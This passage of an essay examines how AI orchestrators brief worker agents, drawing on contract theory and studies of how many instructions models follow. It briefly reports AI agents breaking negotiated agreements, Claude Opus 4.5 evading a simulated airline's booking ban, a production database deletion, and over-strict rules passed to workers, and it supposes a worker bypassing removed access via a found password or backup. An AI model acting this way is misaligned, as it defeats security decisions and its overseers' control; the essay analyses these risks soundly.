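A language model starts with far more of this knowledge than the robot does. Yang and colleagues found that models often meet requirements that nobody wrote down. A worker's defaults therefore act something like implied terms in its brief. But the models did much worse on requirements that applied only in particular circumstances, where the mover's judgement is most useful.

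### Where the comparison fails between two AI agents

A human worker who breaks the implied terms of a job risks being taken to court or damaging their reputation. An AI worker that wastes £120 on a deposit doesn't lose wages or future jobs, and its run ends when it reports back. If it behaves as though it had something to lose, that is because of how its developer trained it. The developer can retrain or replace a model that behaves badly, but that works more slowly than the threat of a bill for the vase does on a human worker.

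The money at stake also isn't the orchestrator's. The orchestrator acts for the manager, and the worker acts for the orchestrator, so neither has any right of its own to decide about the deposit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss Philippe Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to decide in practice. The manager keeps formal authority over her budget, but the worker on the booking page has real authority unless a permission setting stops it.

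Other differences make incomplete briefs less of a problem than incomplete contracts. A builder who discovers a fault halfway through a job can demand more money, which is a major concern in the economics of renegotiation. A worker agent doesn't normally hold out for a better deal. If it has a way to ask, the orchestrator can revise the brief, which only uses some more tokens. Deliberately postponing a decision is therefore more attractive between agents than between firms.

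This assumes that both agents are working for the same person. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents that negotiated contracts with each other and then had to carry them out. The agents left out contingencies that ordinary language would have let them cover, and they broke the agreements when it was convenient. Prompts that forbade this made it less common, but often substantially reduced what the agents gained from the contract. Using AI on both sides evidently doesn't produce complete contracts, though a worker briefed by its own user's orchestrator has less reason to cheat.

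An orchestrator and a worker may also run the same model, which has no close parallel among people. This could help, because the worker may make the same assumptions as the orchestrator. But both could also overlook the same thing, such as vegetarian guests when planning a meal.

### Guessing and asking as default rules

Courts fill some gaps in contracts with default rules, terms that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Unlike a model's default, which is whatever the model tends to do, a legal default is a rule that somebody chose. In a 1989 article, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner challenged the view that default rules should always be majoritarian, meaning what most parties would have wanted. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which reviews the legal literature, describes the purpose of majoritarian rules as saving the parties from having to write everything down.

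Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term the parties would not want, which they called a penalty default, to give the better-informed party a reason to disclose what it knows. Suppose a diner cancels and the booking terms don't cover the deposit. A majoritarian rule would let the restaurant keep it if most diners and restaurants would accept that. A penalty default could require a refund unless the restaurant had explained its terms. Restaurants know their own terms, so most would start explaining them.

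By analogy, a worker that pays the deposit because most managers would approve is applying a majoritarian rule. This saves everyone time, but it fails the managers who would have refused. Heng showed that a worker can't distinguish them from the managers who would approve if everything it can see is identical. A worker that stops and asks is closer to a penalty default, because the delay gives the orchestrator a reason to put the answer in its next brief.

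This is only an analogy, and its second half is weaker. A penalty default works because the informed party knows the rule beforehand and bears the loss. An orchestrator may have no information about when its workers will stop, and it bears no loss from a delay. It may also have no record of the delay by the next job. Feng and colleagues came closer to a real penalty by training an orchestrator on judgements about whether its workers' requests were its fault.

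Even in law, pressuring an informed party to speak doesn't always work, because that party sometimes gains from keeping quiet. Ayres and Gertner's later work therefore bases the choice of rule on why the contract is incomplete. The same test is useful for briefs. If an agent asks about the budget, the orchestrator could learn to include the £40 limit next time, but asking about deposits might not improve the next brief at all, since another manager may feel differently about them.

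*Generative Gap Filling* notes that parties may leave a term out of a contract because they know the law will supply it, which is efficient drafting. Similarly, an orchestrator that knows its workers always look for a free table before paying for one can reasonably leave that instruction out. Counting every omission in a brief as a defect would therefore exaggerate the problem, although this kind of omission is safe only while the worker's default stays the same.

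### How many instructions a model can follow

Even if an orchestrator anticipated every situation and wrote instructions for each, the worker would have to follow a very long list, and models follow long lists less reliably than short ones.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. The strongest reasoning models stayed nearly perfect on lists of up to 150 words or more before declining, while some weaker ones dropped most of the list early. On long lists, models usually left a word out instead of using a variant of it.

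Newer models do far better on this test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, describes repeating the test with models from 2026. They still included every word on a 500-word list, so Arize made the list longer. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss some at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

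Including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow, and Arize cautions that the result doesn't prove models would follow other kinds. A model that scores 99% on 5,000 instructions also fails 50 of them. A worker given a brief often needs to follow every instruction, since the one it misses could be the price limit.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured that. Models had to write a short essay under rules about its length, paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, together with lists of required and forbidden words. The table shows how often three of the five models met every rule:

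| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Some of this decline is simple multiplication. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, with independent errors, will follow all of 10 rules 90% of the time and all of 40 only 67% of the time. But multiplication doesn't explain all of Sonnet 5's decline. If it had handled every group of 10 rules as well as it handled the first 10, it would have met all 40 about 77% of the time (0.938⁴) instead of 24%. Each rule apparently became harder to follow as the list grew.

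Eliav also presented the rules as bullet points, plain text, prose and tables. The layout made little difference, except that Gemini did much worse with prose and tables once there were 40 rules. A structured format may help an orchestrator remember what to include, but these results give little reason to think it helps the worker follow more of the instructions.

The limit is much lower when the rules are harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) combined up to 12 constraints from a set of 36. Some were close to puzzles, such as writing a sentence that correctly reports its own length. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three or fewer. Asking a model to plan first didn't help, and letting it check and revise its answer, or try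 five times, raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

The kind of constraint made a large difference. When it was the only constraint, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time and wrote an exact number of sentences 100% of the time. Across all the tests, including those with many constraints, the figures were 90% and 54%. Vasileva suggests that models struggle most with constraints they have to keep track of throughout a response. "No more than £40 a head" needs only one check, at the time of booking, so an agent given a long brief would probably follow it more reliably than the headline results imply. The agent might follow it less reliably over a long job, since Gamage found that models became less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation went on.

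A sensible brief for the team dinner has perhaps eight instructions, all easier than these puzzles, and current models should manage them. But the worker also has to follow its standing prompt and perhaps a project's house rules. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on the long instructions of real agent applications and found that compliance generally fell as the instructions grew longer or included more constraints. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), which reviews this research, reports that even the best model in that test fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Those models are old now, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

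*AGENTIF* suggests splitting a long set of instructions into subtasks with shorter ones. Orchestrators do this, but each split creates another brief that can leave out part of the original instructions.

If a worker drops an instruction, it follows its default as if the instruction had never been there. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that a dropped instruction raises no error. An orchestrator that adds 30 lines to cover trivial possibilities may make the worker less likely to follow the one instruction that matters.

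Extra instructions can also distort the work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic result that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, it can be better to leave those parts out of the contract. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may teach to the test and neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, an orchestrator that replaces "a nice atmosphere" with "a review score of at least 4.5" might get a highly rated restaurant that is too loud for conversation.

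### A job that a format can settle

None of this shows that the remaining gaps matter. They may be rare, or so trivial that nobody minds how a worker fills them, and on some jobs that is very likely true.

Suppose an orchestrator asks a worker to extract the supplier, date, currency and total from 1,000 invoices. The brief can specify the column names, the date format and whether totals include tax. It can also tell the worker to leave any missing or unclear value blank and flag the row, which covers torn pages, coffee stains and most other problems nobody thought of. A program can check that every date is valid and that the tax adds up.

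A few decisions will remain, such as whether a credit note counts as an invoice. A worker that gets this wrong may repeat the mistake in every similar row, but someone can correct the rule and rerun the job. The counterargument is right about this job, because two models with quite different characters should produce nearly the same table, and the differences would mostly come from ability.

If another system automatically pays the amounts in the table, a wrong guess about a credit note now sends money to the wrong place, even though the brief is just as complete as before.

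### A job that uncovers its own problems

Suppose the brief is "Find out why the nightly sales report is failing and fix it." The worker discovers that the account used to run the report can no longer read one of the customer databases. It also finds an administrator's password in a settings file that would let it restore access in seconds.

The orchestrator couldn't have included instructions for this problem, because the job was to find out what the problem was. Somebody may have removed the access by accident, or the security team may have removed it on purpose because the report exposed customers' addresses. The worker could use the password, look for a record of the change, ask, or stop and report what it found.

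A general rule would help here, as it did with the deposit. "Don't use credentials you weren't given, and don't change permissions without approval" rules out using the password. A developer can put that rule in the standing prompt for every job, and can also keep administrators' passwords out of the worker's reach.

But suppose the worker can already open last night's backup, which contains the same customer data. It could get the report working by reading the backup, without new credentials or permission changes. That would obey the rule but might defeat the purpose of removing the access. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar when it got round the simulated airline's ban on changing bookings. Someone could add a rule about backups, but the data may also be in a cached copy or a colleague's spreadsheet.

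A broader rule, such as "don't work around access restrictions", covers all of these, but the worker then has to judge whether reading a backup is a workaround or ordinary use of a file it has permission to open. Its default still affects that judgment. The rule is an improvement because it narrows the question and gives a model that would never have thought about the security team a reason to do so. Models may also differ less in how they interpret a clear rule than in what they do without one, although nobody seems to have measured this for briefs.

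The alternative is to require approval for anything the brief doesn't explicitly allow. That would settle the backup question, but it would also stop the worker from opening most of the files it needs to find the fault. Xu and colleagues saw a version of this when orchestrators passed down rules that were too strict for the job.

### Weighing the gaps by their stakes

The invoice job may well leave more gaps than the repair job, so comparing the number of gaps would be misleading. A better measure is the total expected harm, found by multiplying the chance that each gap comes up by the chance that the worker then fills it badly and by the harm that would result, and adding up the results.

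Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the invoices contain 20 unclear cases, the worker gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and each mistake costs £5 to correct. The expected cost is £10. Suppose also that the permission problem comes up in one repair job in a hundred, the worker handles it badly 10% of the time, and the resulting leak of customer data costs £50,000. The expected cost is £50 per job, five times as much, even though the problem is rare.

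This also affects how a developer should test a specification. In a trial of 50 repair jobs, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the permission problem never occurs, and the brief would then look complete. To find out how the worker handles the problem, the developer would have to create it deliberately.

There are few real figures for these quantities. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, which suggests that high-stakes decisions are a small share of what agents do. The deletion of a production database at PocketOS suggests how much damage one of them can do. Neither shows how often a high-stakes decision falls in a gap that a reasonable brief would have left open, and the strong reading of the argument about defaults depends heavily on that frequency.
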